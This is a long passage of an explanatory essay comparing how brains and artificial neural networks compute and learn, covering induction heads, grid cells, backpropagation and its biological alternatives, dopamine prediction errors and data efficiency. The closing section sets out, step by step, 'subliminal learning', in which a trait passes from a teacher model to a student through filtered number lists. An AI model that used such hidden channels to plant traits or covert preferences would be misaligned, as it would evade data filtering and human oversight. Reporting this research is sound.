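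Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist on the team, told the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Carney researchers show that large language model AIs can reproduce mechanisms* that there might be something "natural" about this solution, since the network could have done the task in many other ways. But when the team trained 20 more networks from different random starting points, all scored at least 94 per cent and only five were perfect. Three of those five soon passed both tests for gating. Many of the imperfect networks failed them, with scores as low as 49 per cent, and probably relied on some other shortcut. Gating thus seems to be how transformers perform this task reliably, but they don't always learn it.

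That looks like convergence, but the task itself explains much of the similarity, since any system that does it perfectly must keep the boxes apart and disregard what it is told to ignore. The transformer's design also contributes, because its keys and queries already work as labels and searches. The word "gate" obscures a difference too. In Frank's theory, an ignored item never enters the store, whereas a transformer still has the item in its input, labelled so that later queries pass over it. The comparison is also with a theory of the brain, not with recordings from people doing the same task.

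The design of the network can matter as much as the task. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) point out that recurrent networks trained to remember arbitrary sequences develop separate slots for the items, like those in the prefrontal cortex. Recurrent networks with an added external memory end up working more like the hippocampus, the brain region central to remembering events and places.

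Induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022, are a better-known part of real language models. An attention head is one of the units in a layer that direct attention. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. If "Levent Alpöge" appears early in a text, the head makes "Alpöge" more likely the next time "Levent" appears.

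Human memory does something similar. When people recall a list of words in any order, remembering one word tends to bring back its neighbours on the list, more often the word after it than the word before. In 2024 Li Ji-An, Corey Zhou, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar compared induction heads with a standard model of this effect, in which each memory is stored with the mental context in which it formed, and recalling a word brings that context back. They found heads with similar biases, mostly in the middle and late layers of LLMs. Removing these heads made the models worse at learning from examples in their input.

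This match is more interesting than the one for gating, because list recall can be done without any such bias. But LLMs are trained to predict the next token, which strongly favors attending to what followed a word when it appeared earlier. The forward bias alone is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. A tendency to go back to the preceding word as well would be stronger evidence, because copying the word that followed doesn't require it.

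### Finding the way

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places as an animal moves, and those places form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Place cells, in the hippocampus, typically fire in one spot. Grid cells probably help an animal track its position by adding up its movements, which is called path integration. From 2018 onwards, several groups trained recurrent networks to do this and found units that looked like grid cells, although nobody had built them in.

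In 2022 James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens linked transformers to the hippocampus. An existing model of the hippocampus stores each thing an animal sees together with the animal's position, and later uses the position to retrieve what the animal saw there. Attention can do the same if positions serve as keys and queries and the things seen serve as values. Whittington and colleagues showed that a transformer whose position signal changes with movement is mathematically very close to the hippocampal model and develops units like grid and place cells. Ordinary LLMs are less similar to that model because their position signal records only where a token comes in a text.

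Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete replied to the wider claims in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks on path integration. Most learned the task, but few developed grid cells, and those that did depended on particular choices by the researchers, such as the exact shape of the place-cell signal the network had to produce. If most networks can path-integrate without grid cells, the task alone does not explain why animals have them, and a modeller who adjusts the settings until grid cells appear has not predicted them.

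Whittington and Dorrell argue that a few biological facts settle what the task leaves open. A neuron cannot fire at a rate below zero, and firing uses energy. If two neurons have to represent two unrelated quantities under these limits, the arrangement that uses the least energy usually gives each neuron one quantity instead of mixing both in each. Whittington and Dorrell cite models in which such limits, together with the structure of the task, produce the triangular pattern of grid cells.

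Whittington and Dorrell also give a small example of how a network's algorithm can depend on circumstances. The network has to learn "exclusive or", but a third input also indicates the answer, by a margin that can be large or small. When the margin is large, the network reads the third input, using two hidden neurons. When it is small, the network uses four neurons, one for each case. They show that the energy cost of the two solutions can explain the change.

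This is a reasonable reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, because the limits come from biology and not from the result the modeller wants. But it does not show that the earlier simulations were right, and Whittington is defending a line of research he helped start. He and Dorrell concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". If they are right, grid cells come from both the task and the brain's biological limits, and networks should share them only where they face similar limits.

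### Symbols in the network

Arithmetic, memory and navigation are small tasks, but an older argument concerns thought in general. In 1988 Zenon Pylyshyn, who had earlier defined strong equivalence, and Jerry Fodor argued that human thinking works on symbols, separate units that combine according to rules. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". They argued that a symbolic system has this ability automatically, but that the neural networks of the time did not and so could not be good models of the mind.

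Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reply that networks now have the abilities once thought to require symbols. Networks can combine ideas in new ways, and about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Human thought also departs from the symbolic ideal. People, like LLMs, let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. Griffiths and colleagues therefore place symbols at Marr's computational level. In their view, logic and grammar describe the problems that minds have to solve, but minds solve them by a process less like following rules.

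A year later, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that the insides of networks look more symbolic than this suggests. (R. Thomas McCoy is an author of both papers.) They started by asking how a list of numbers can represent order. If a network simply added a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, another author of the 2026 paper, proposed multiplying the vector for each item (the filler) by a vector for its position (the role), then adding up the results. For example, if A is 1, C is 3, first position is (1, 0) and second position is (0, 1), then CA is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC is (1, 3).

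McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the internal states of seven LLMs, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 XL. They could replace a network's states with the formula's output with little or no change in behaviour. When they edited the role of "clever" to move it from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved, as predicted, as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In a detailed study of one model, the formula worked for arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, and it handled combinations of word and role that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

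The edits show that the network uses this structure, but they reveal more about how it stores information than about the steps that follow. The result also doesn't settle the argument in favour of Fodor and Pylyshyn. They thought the structure had to be part of the machinery of the mind, but these networks learned it without anyone building it in. Nobody has made comparable edits in a human brain, so people and LLMs may both keep track of who did what to whom but do it in different ways.

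The cause of the match is also uncertain. As Griffiths and colleagues point out, LLMs learn from text and code that symbolic systems produced, so a network that predicts such data well is likely to pick up its structure. People meet the same kind of structure throughout their lives, but they learn from far less data. A human learner needs an estimated 10 million to 100 million words of language, while an LLM uses trillions, and LLMs trained on the human amount are much less capable.

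## Comparing how brains and artificial networks learn

People become fluent from far fewer words than an LLM needs. Their brains may learn by a better rule, or they may start with more built in. Engineers wrote the LLM's learning algorithm, but nobody knows the brain's, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has just one.

### Whether the cortex has one way of learning

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex consists of copies of one small processing unit, the column, which treats any input the same way. On this view, an area handles vision or movement only because of what it connects to. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, quotes his remark that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". His anatomical evidence was that a very thin cylinder of cortex seemed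 to contain about 110 neurons almost everywhere.

*The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that later work has not supported a standard unit. In monkeys, for example, the dendrites of one type of neuron become larger and more complex from one visual area to the next. The primary visual cortex of primates was always an exception, with about 270 neurons per cylinder. Anatomists also cannot find where one column ends and the next begins, and partly for this reason *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) considers retiring the term.

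But two patches of cortex could differ in their wiring and still learn by the same rule, as large and small transformers do. The best-known evidence for a shared rule comes from experiments on ferrets, which Makin and Krakauer (2023) describe in *Against cortical reorganisation*. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the relay station that normally supplies the auditory cortex. When the animals grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does. In a later experiment, rewired ferrets learned to report whether they had seen a light or heard a sound. They could do this while relying mainly on the rewired pathway. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex badly impaired their ability to detect the light but not the sound.

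Jacob Cannell argued in 2015 that such results were decisive. He described the brain as a "universal learning machine", in which the genome supplies a learning rule, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and a person learns all the important mental procedures. He contrasted this with the view, held by evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that the mind evolved many specialised mechanisms. Cannell also pointed to blind people who find their way by clicking and listening for echoes, which they process largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

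Makin and Krakauer reject this reading. They argue that the cortex cannot take on just any function, even early in life, and that apparent takeovers usually strengthen connections and abilities an area already had. They point out that the ferrets only had to notice a light, which doesn't require the map of angles that supposedly made their auditory cortex visual.

This objection weakens the idea that a cortical area can take on any function, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of a shared learning rule. The original researchers explained their result by suggesting that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on any input, and Makin and Krakauer accept that the two areas share a similar basic architecture. If so, the auditory cortex could make some use of visual input without fundamentally changing how it works.

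Another argument for specialisation is that the same areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone. Cannell argued that the visual cortex is visual because it lies where the visual input arrives. That could explain the primary sensory areas, but some specialisation in later areas appears very early. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) found that *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports that regions of the cortex respond selectively to scenes in babies of two to nine months, before they can move around on their own. Neither finding shows that this specialisation is innate, because a baby has a lot of visual experience in two months.

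Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, defends a version of uniformity that doesn't need identical columns. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he compares the differences between areas to different settings of one learning algorithm, such as its speed or number of layers. He observes that six-layered cortex changes gradually into the simpler three-layered kind. He argues that unrelated algorithms could not change into each other this way, because no series of useful programs connects, for example, one that solves logic puzzles to one that sorts lists. But quicksort and insertion sort are different algorithms, and a series of small, useful steps leads from one to the other. Gradual change is therefore good evidence that two areas are related, but weaker evidence that they work in the same way.

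### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes also hypothesizes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than chance, like those of a network with random weights, and become useful only through learning. This "learning subsystem" includes the cortex and the striatum (together about 80 per cent of the brain), the cerebellum (another 10 per cent) and a few smaller structures.

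He calls the remainder, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, the steering subsystem. The genome largely specifies its circuits, and they work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run.

The steering subsystem also trains the rest of the brain. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes suggests that squirrels and people have cortices that run broadly similar learning algorithms. He gives an admittedly oversimplified explanation that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status because their brainstems reward different things. In the same way, one AI program can become good at either chess or Go, depending on the reward and the data.

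Even if a brain learns from scratch, the genome still provides its learning algorithm, its large-scale wiring and the signals that drive learning, so it is not a blank slate. Some instinctive behaviour may even depend on learning. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with a sense of how its song should sound but has to learn by trial and error how to produce it.

As part of his evidence, he cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who concluded that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that each combine a few incoming signals. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify all their connections, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the combinations are random,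 the neurons that receive them have to learn what they mean. This is a good argument about fine wiring, but a genome could leave the details to chance and still prepare an area of cortex to respond to faces.

Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort its neurons into thousands of types by the genes they use, provide another kind of support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, observe that the regions with the most neurons do not have the most types. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum largely repeat the same few types, while the brainstem and hypothalamus contain many specialised ones. Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's division. A region that learns can grow by adding copies of the same parts, whereas each reflex or drive needs its own circuit. Their finding fits the idea that the cortex uses similar machinery throughout. It is weaker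 evidence that this machinery starts out useless, because the same cell types could have evolved different connections in different places.

Byrnes says he is unsure how many neuroscientists would agree with him. He finds the hypothesis convincing mainly because it has helped him explain many other facts about the brain. That is a reasonable ground for pursuing it, but it is hard for anyone else to check. Psychologists who believe in innate mental modules reject the hypothesis.

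The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone takes a similar view in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have neglected the signals that determine what a network learns. Since 2016 he has argued that the brain evolved many such signals, each training a different part of the cortex. An LLM's pre-training has only one, the error in predicting the next token. If Marblestone is right, a brain and an AI could change their connections by the same rule and still learn very different things.

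### What backpropagation needs

When a network gets something wrong, its learning rule has to determine which of its many connections should change, and in which direction. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and backpropagation solves it by calculating an error for every unit. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) gives the formula:

e = r′ · Wᵀe↑

Here e↑ is the list of errors in the layer above, and r′ is how sharply a unit's output changes with its input. W holds the weights that carry signals up, and Wᵀ holds the same weights arranged to carry errors down.

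Suppose a unit connects to two units above it with weights of 2 and −1. The first upper unit's output should have been 0.3 higher, and the second's 0.1 higher. If r′ is 1, the lower unit's error is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.1 = 0.5, so it should have been more active. Each of its incoming weights then changes in proportion to 0.5 times the signal that arrived through it.

The calculation uses the weights 2 and −1 twice, once to send signals up and once to send errors down. A computer can look them up again. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so in a brain the errors would have to return through other synapses, and no known mechanism gives those synapses the same strengths as the forward ones. If the return connections had strengths of −1 and 2, the lower unit would receive −1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = −0.1 and would become less active when it should become more active. Stephen Grossberg named this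 the weight transport problem in 1987, and Francis Crick emphasized it two years later.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists two further objections from a review by James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz. A synapse would need an error that depends on events elsewhere in the network, but it has direct access only to what happens nearby. Real neurons also communicate in all-or-nothing spikes, so r′ has no clear value. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) adds that backpropagation requires separate periods for learning and for use, which brains are unlikely to have.

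### Substitutes that neurons might manage

Researchers have proposed many ways around these objections. The simplest, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random connections, as described in *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025). Small networks learn this way because their forward weights gradually align with the random return weights. The method has worked much less well in deep networks on hard tasks.

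The Kolen–Pollack method makes the forward and return weights converge by giving both weights in each pair the same changes and shrinking them a little at every step. Suppose a forward weight is 2, its return partner is 0.5, and both shrink by 10 per cent a step. The difference between them falls from 1.5 to about 0.18 after 20 steps, whatever else the network learns. But the two synapses must receive identical changes, which is also hard to achieve in noisy living tissue. Another method, the weight mirror, injects random noise into a layer and estimates the forward weights from the resulting activity. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) objects that both methods need an extra process that runs outside normal use and learning.

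Other proposals drop the backward pass of errors. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the one below, and the connections change to reduce the mismatch, which neurons can measure locally. In target propagation, the upper layer sends down a target for the activity of the layer below. In equilibrium propagation, the network settles twice, once freely and once with its output nudged towards the right answer. Under certain conditions, all three approximate the changes that backpropagation would make to the connections.

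One family of models relies on the shape of cortical neurons. Many of these neurons have a long dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the brain and receives feedback from other areas, while sensory input arrives nearer the cell body. A neuron could therefore keep its teaching signal apart from its ordinary input without separate periods for learning and use. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* simulates a network that works this way. Each neuron calculates its error in its own dendrite, as the difference between top-down excitation and inhibition from neighbouring cells.

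According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, none of the alternatives yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing chips. That is a reason for engineers to keep using backpropagation, but fit with computer chips had no bearing on how brains evolved. The number of proposals undermines the claim that brains could not do anything like backpropagation, but it gives little reason to believe that they do it in any particular way.

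Byrnes suggests that much of the brain may avoid the problem. Training a single layer is easy for neurons because each neuron's error depends directly on the result. A brain could mix its inputs at random in a very large layer that never changes, where some of the mixtures would be useful by chance, and then train only the connections that follow. Byrnes thinks the granule cells do this mixing.

### Recording a teaching signal

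Until recently, nobody had found teaching signals for individual neurons in a brain. Researchers didn't know what any given neuron ought to be doing, so they couldn't recognise a signal to increase or decrease its activity. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by designing a task in which they decided what the neurons should do. Their paper, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, was published in *Nature* in February 2026.

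Researchers picked two groups of four or five neurons in the cortex of each of six mice and connected them to a striped pattern on a screen. The difference in activity between the groups rotated the pattern, and the mouse got a reward when the stripes reached a target angle. To get the reward, the mouse had to make one group more active than the other. All six mice learned to do this, mostly by reducing the activity of the second group.

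The researchers compared activity high in each neuron's dendrite with activity near its cell body. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendrites of the first group responded more strongly than expected from the activity near their cell bodies, and those of the second group more weakly. When the pattern was moving away, this reversed. A signal broadcast to every neuron would have affected both groups in the same way. When the researchers used light to switch on inhibitory cells that damp these dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice no longer learned properly.

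This is the best evidence so far that a brain can send different teaching signals to different neurons, as backpropagation does. It removes an objection to backpropagation-like learning, but it doesn't identify the rule the brain uses, because several of the substitutes for backpropagation also give each neuron its own signal. The signals differed from those of standard backpropagation, since they followed how fast the error was changing rather than its size. They were also faint, and the researchers could use them to predict success or failure before the outcome of a trial only 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

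The neurons in the experiment controlled the screen directly, so it also doesn't show how a brain might calculate an error for a neuron many steps away from any result, which is the hardest part of credit assignment. Francioni and colleagues say it remains unclear how far the dendritic activity serves to change synapses and how far it is part of the brain's ongoing computation. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, September 2026) reports that dendrites and cell bodies also carry different information in the frontal cortex of mice learning a movement task. The models need dendrites that work partly on their own, but such dendrites could serve other purposes too.

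### Learning from reward

Brains also broadcast some teaching signals widely, including dopamine. Mark Harnett, who led the mouse study, told MIT that learning from such signals works but is inefficient, because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". Learning from dopamine is nevertheless the brain's closest known match to a learning rule from AI.

The rule is temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning. It extends the Rescorla–Wagner model of the gambler, in which the error is r − V, the reward minus the expected reward. The temporal-difference error also includes what the learner expects to happen next:

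error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) and V(next) are the total future reward the learner expects at this moment and the next. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If you expect 0.5, receive 1 and expect nothing further, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and your estimate for this situation should rise.

The extra term lets good news count before any reward arrives. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and take γ as 1:

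- Before any learning, the juice is a surprise, and the error when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.
- After learning, the light itself is the surprise, and the error when it comes on is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.
- The juice that follows is no longer a surprise, and its error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
- If the juice fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave as this rule predicts. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a signal predicts juice, they fire at the signal instead, and they fall briefly silent if the juice does not come. The match is impressive because the rule predicts when an internal quantity should rise and fall, as well as what the animal does. Rothschild sees it as a sign that brains, like AI systems, turn the hard problem of learning to act into the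 easier one of correcting their own predictions.

Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2022. They think animals learn more by looking back from a reward to find its cause than by predicting forward from a signal, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They gave mice sugar water at random, unpredictable times. The dopamine response grew as the rewards continued, which should not happen on the prediction-error account. Defenders of temporal-difference learning reply that it can reproduce many such results under different assumptions about how the animal divides its experience into situations. They may be right, but the more freedom modellers have to choose those assumptions, the weaker the evidence from each success.

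Dopamine may also have more than one function. Marblestone describes songbirds with dopamine neurons that respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from an older bird, and not to food. The error signal switches off when the bird sings to a possible mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends signals to its own part of the fly's learning centre. If mammals are similar, the single V in the formula stands for many predictions.

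Even if the formula is right, it gives only the error and doesn't determine which connections deep in a network should change. AI systems that learn from reward usually use backpropagation for that. The match is also closer for AI systems that learn to play games than for LLMs, because pre-training has no reward to predict.

### How much experience each needs

Leading LLMs train on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many as the roughly 100 million words a child has heard by age 12. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 50,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens.

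Counting only words is unfair to the LLM, though, because a child has already learned a great deal about dogs by seeing, hearing and touching them before learning the word. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after years of moving about among solid objects. In a 2018 study, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this kind of background knowledge helps people play a simple video game. People normally finished the game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't tell a ladder from a hazard by looking, people took more than 20 minutes and moved about almost at random. A reinforcement learning program was slower than people at the original game, but most of the disguises made little difference to its performance because it had started without that knowledge.

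Earlier experience therefore explains some of the gap, but the amount of sensory data probably doesn't. Most of that data is visual, and people born blind grow up just as intelligent as everyone else.

Another reply is that evolution did the pre-training, but the human genome is too small to contain a trained set of weights. It has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each, to describe the whole body, while the brain has trillions of connections. Evolution can pass on a good layout, a good learning rule and well-chosen reward signals, as Byrnes's hypothesis allows, but these correspond to the decisions an engineer makes before training starts. If they explain why children need so little data, then the brain's way of learning is better in that respect, however long evolution took to find it.

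Size may matter too. The human brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, more than any LLM is known to have weights, and larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at DeepMind summarised this in 2022 with the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Making N larger shrinks only the middle term, so the last term stays high if D is small. If the formula held for brains, size alone could not make up for a child's small supply of words. But it describes transformers trained in the usual way, and the brain may not follow it.

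AI can learn from much less data when its designers make that a priority. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, builds a model of an Atari game as it plays and tries out moves inside the model. After about two hours of play, its average score across 26 games was more than twice the human benchmark, though it did badly on games where rewards are rare. It learns more from each moment of play by doing much more computing. LLM developers have had less reason to do this because text has been plentiful.

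The gap in data does not prove that the brain has a fundamentally better learning algorithm. A fair test would give a network something like a person's first 17 years of experience and then 30 hours of driving lessons. No known general-purpose algorithm has passed this test.

### Learning after training, and the cost in energy

People keep learning throughout their lives, while most LLMs stop changing when their developers release them. Marblestone writes that no current AI learns fully continuously. A person who hears a new colleague's name on Monday may still know it on Friday because some synapses have changed. An LLM can use the name as long as it remains in the text it is reading, but its weights stay the same. Developers often compensate by having the model save notes and reread them later, which keeps the information outside the network.

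An LLM can learn a lot from what it reads in a prompt. A good one will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing a single example. The result resembles fast human learning, but it happens entirely in the network's temporary activity. In a brain, temporary activity and lasting change happen together, so the distinction between running an algorithm and learning one is much sharper in an LLM than in a person.

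Updating an artificial network's weights continuously is difficult because all its skills share the same weights, so training on new material alone tends to damage old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to an influential theory from 1995, the brain deals with this problem by using two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, often during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually alongside older ones. DeepMind borrowed the idea of replay for the system that learned to play Atari games in 2013. Such an arrangement could be combined with backpropagation, so a difference in how long learning continues does not by itself imply a different rule for changing connections.

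The brain also uses little energy, about 20 watts, or roughly 3,200 kilowatt-hours over 18 years. Google researchers estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, some 400 times as much. Later models have needed far more. But a developer can train a model once and use it for millions of people, whereas every child has to learn separately. Using a trained model can also take little energy. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini app took 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 43 seconds. Long reasoning and work by AI agents take much more.

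Much of the difference lies in the implementation. A synapse stores a connection's strength in the same place where it uses it, while a chip uses much of its energy moving numbers between memory and processor. The learning rule matters too. *Local processors* (2026) points out that backpropagation has to calculate new derivatives for the whole network at every update, which error signals within each dendrite would avoid. That could save energy on chips built to resemble neurons. On the chips that train today's LLMs, many of the brain-inspired alternatives would use more energy than backpropagation, because they have to run the network several times before each weight update.

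## Four things that copying can mean

Keeping memory separate from the processor makes chips use so much energy, but it also makes an AI easy to copy. Its weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can load it onto other chips. In a brain, the connections that hold what a person knows are part of living cells, so there is no file to copy. People who talk about copying human thought into machines may therefore mean different things.

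| Kind of copying | What it transfers | What it loses | Does it need a shared algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person's outputs | The outputs, and whatever skill it takes to produce them | Anything that leaves no trace in the outputs | No |
| Re-implementing the brain's learning algorithm | The ability to learn as people do | Everything that any person has learned | Yes, for learning, though the learned algorithms may differ |
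| Simulating one particular brain | That person's skills and memories, if it works | Whatever the scan or the simulation leaves out | Yes, at the level of detail of the simulation |
| Duplicating an AI's weights | Everything the network has learned | Only its temporary activity, such as a conversation in progress | The duplicate has the original's algorithm, which need not resemble a person's |

LLMs are pre-trained to imitate human writing on a huge scale, and Centaur was trained more narrowly to imitate people's choices. In both cases, the model can use any method that produces the right outputs.

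Byrnes expects re-implementation from future AI. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that could invent science and carry out big projects using the same algorithmic tricks as human brains. It would not simulate any particular person's brain, and it need not have human drives. The learning algorithm to be copied would be small. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, explains in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that a few lines of code specify how a simulated network learns, while its trillions of connection strengths come from the data. Nobody can yet write those lines for the brain, and a machine that ran them would start out knowing as little as a newborn.

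Whole-brain emulation, by contrast, means simulating a particular brain. Engineers would need an extremely detailed scan, but they would not have to understand the algorithm, because they would reproduce the parts that carry it out.

Duplication is the only one of these that is already routine. A trillion weights of 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Duplicating them doesn't require knowing what the network does with them, so a useless network with random weights is just as easy to duplicate as the best LLM.

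### Whether imitation copies the procedure

Imitation matters most for today's AI because it has given machines many human skills. Researchers disagree about whether it has also taught them to use those skills the way humans do.

Byrnes thinks LLMs learn from people in a way that brains do not. If the next letter in a training text is "a", pre-training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

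A person who watches someone else also learns to predict what they will see and hear next. But to act, they have to send commands to their own arms and mouth, and there is no simple way to translate a predicted sight or sound into those commands. According to Byrnes, people imitate each other because they want to, and the wanting ultimately comes from the brain's reward signals. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pre-trained LLM imitates both kinds of people without wanting anything.

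Byrnes estimates that 99 per cent of an LLM's competence comes from imitation, and supports this with partly invented numbers. A model's chance of solving a hard mathematical problem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pre-training, 1 per cent after learning from human or AI ratings, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pre-training then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten of improvement. This is 95 per cent, slightly below Byrnes's figure but still nearly all of the improvement.

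This way of counting favours pre-training, because getting from random letters to readable mathematics covers most of the powers of ten. Byrnes also warned that his estimate might no longer hold if developers did much more reinforcement learning.

The argument is strongest as a claim about learning. If Byrnes is right, people and LLMs acquire behaviour from examples by different mechanisms. They could still end up with the same learned algorithm, since a child taught to carry when adding and a network that picks up carrying from text could take the same steps.

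### What a good predictor has to work out

The opposing argument is that nobody can predict text really well without recovering the process that produced it. Hinton is its best-known defender. In *"잘 맞추니 이해했다?" 물리학자가 본 힌튼의 오만과 신념*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, a physicist summarizes Hinton's reasoning. Predicting the next word requires a model of the world, and AI predicts the next word very well, so it must have such a model. The physicist finds much of Hinton's view plausible but asks whether predicting well is enough.

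Part of the argument is clearly right. A large network could store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. But there are more than 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store, so a network that adds them reliably must have learned some method. In a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton said that networks don't literally remember their data but find regularities and extend them to new cases, which is how one could recognise a unicorn it had never seen.

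A model that reproduces a writer's text may not use the writer's method. When a text contains "36 + 59 = 95" with no working, a network that carries gets the same loss as one that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, so training doesn't favour the human method. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have learned the second method, although the people who wrote its training text mostly carry. When writers set out their working, the loss does depend on the steps, and a model learns to write them out too. Imitation can therefore copy a human procedure to the extent that people have put it into words, but people don't write down much of what they do when they add, recognise a face or choose a word.

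Predicting text can even require a procedure that the writer did not use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made this point in 2023 with lists of numbers and their prime factors. Suppose someone multiplies 59 by 61 and writes "3599 = 59 × 61". A model that predicts the text from left to right has to find the factors of 3599, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. A perfect predictor of such a list would be doing something the writer could not.

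The best version of Hinton's case therefore concerns the function. A model that predicted what a person would write in every situation, including their mistakes, would have to track everything that affects their writing, but it could do so through different steps than the person's mind uses.

### Networks that imitate other networks

Researchers can test imitation under better conditions when the system imitated is another network. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's text, from the probabilities the teacher gave to all the possible next tokens, or from both. The probabilities carry much more information about the teacher.

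In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a strange result of distillation, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. Throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
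4. Train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student named the teacher's animal much more often than before, although the training data contained only numbers. The preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues explained mathematically why a shared starting point should matter. In a toy version, a network has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Training the teacher to like owls raises b to 0.4, which also changes its answer about numbers to 0.4. The student starts from the same zeros and is trained only to give 0.4 as its answer about numbers. Because a and b affect that answer equally, gradient descent raises each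 to 0.2. The student has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls without any training on owls. If the student's answer about numbers were a + c instead, a and c would each rise to 0.2, and b would stay at 0.

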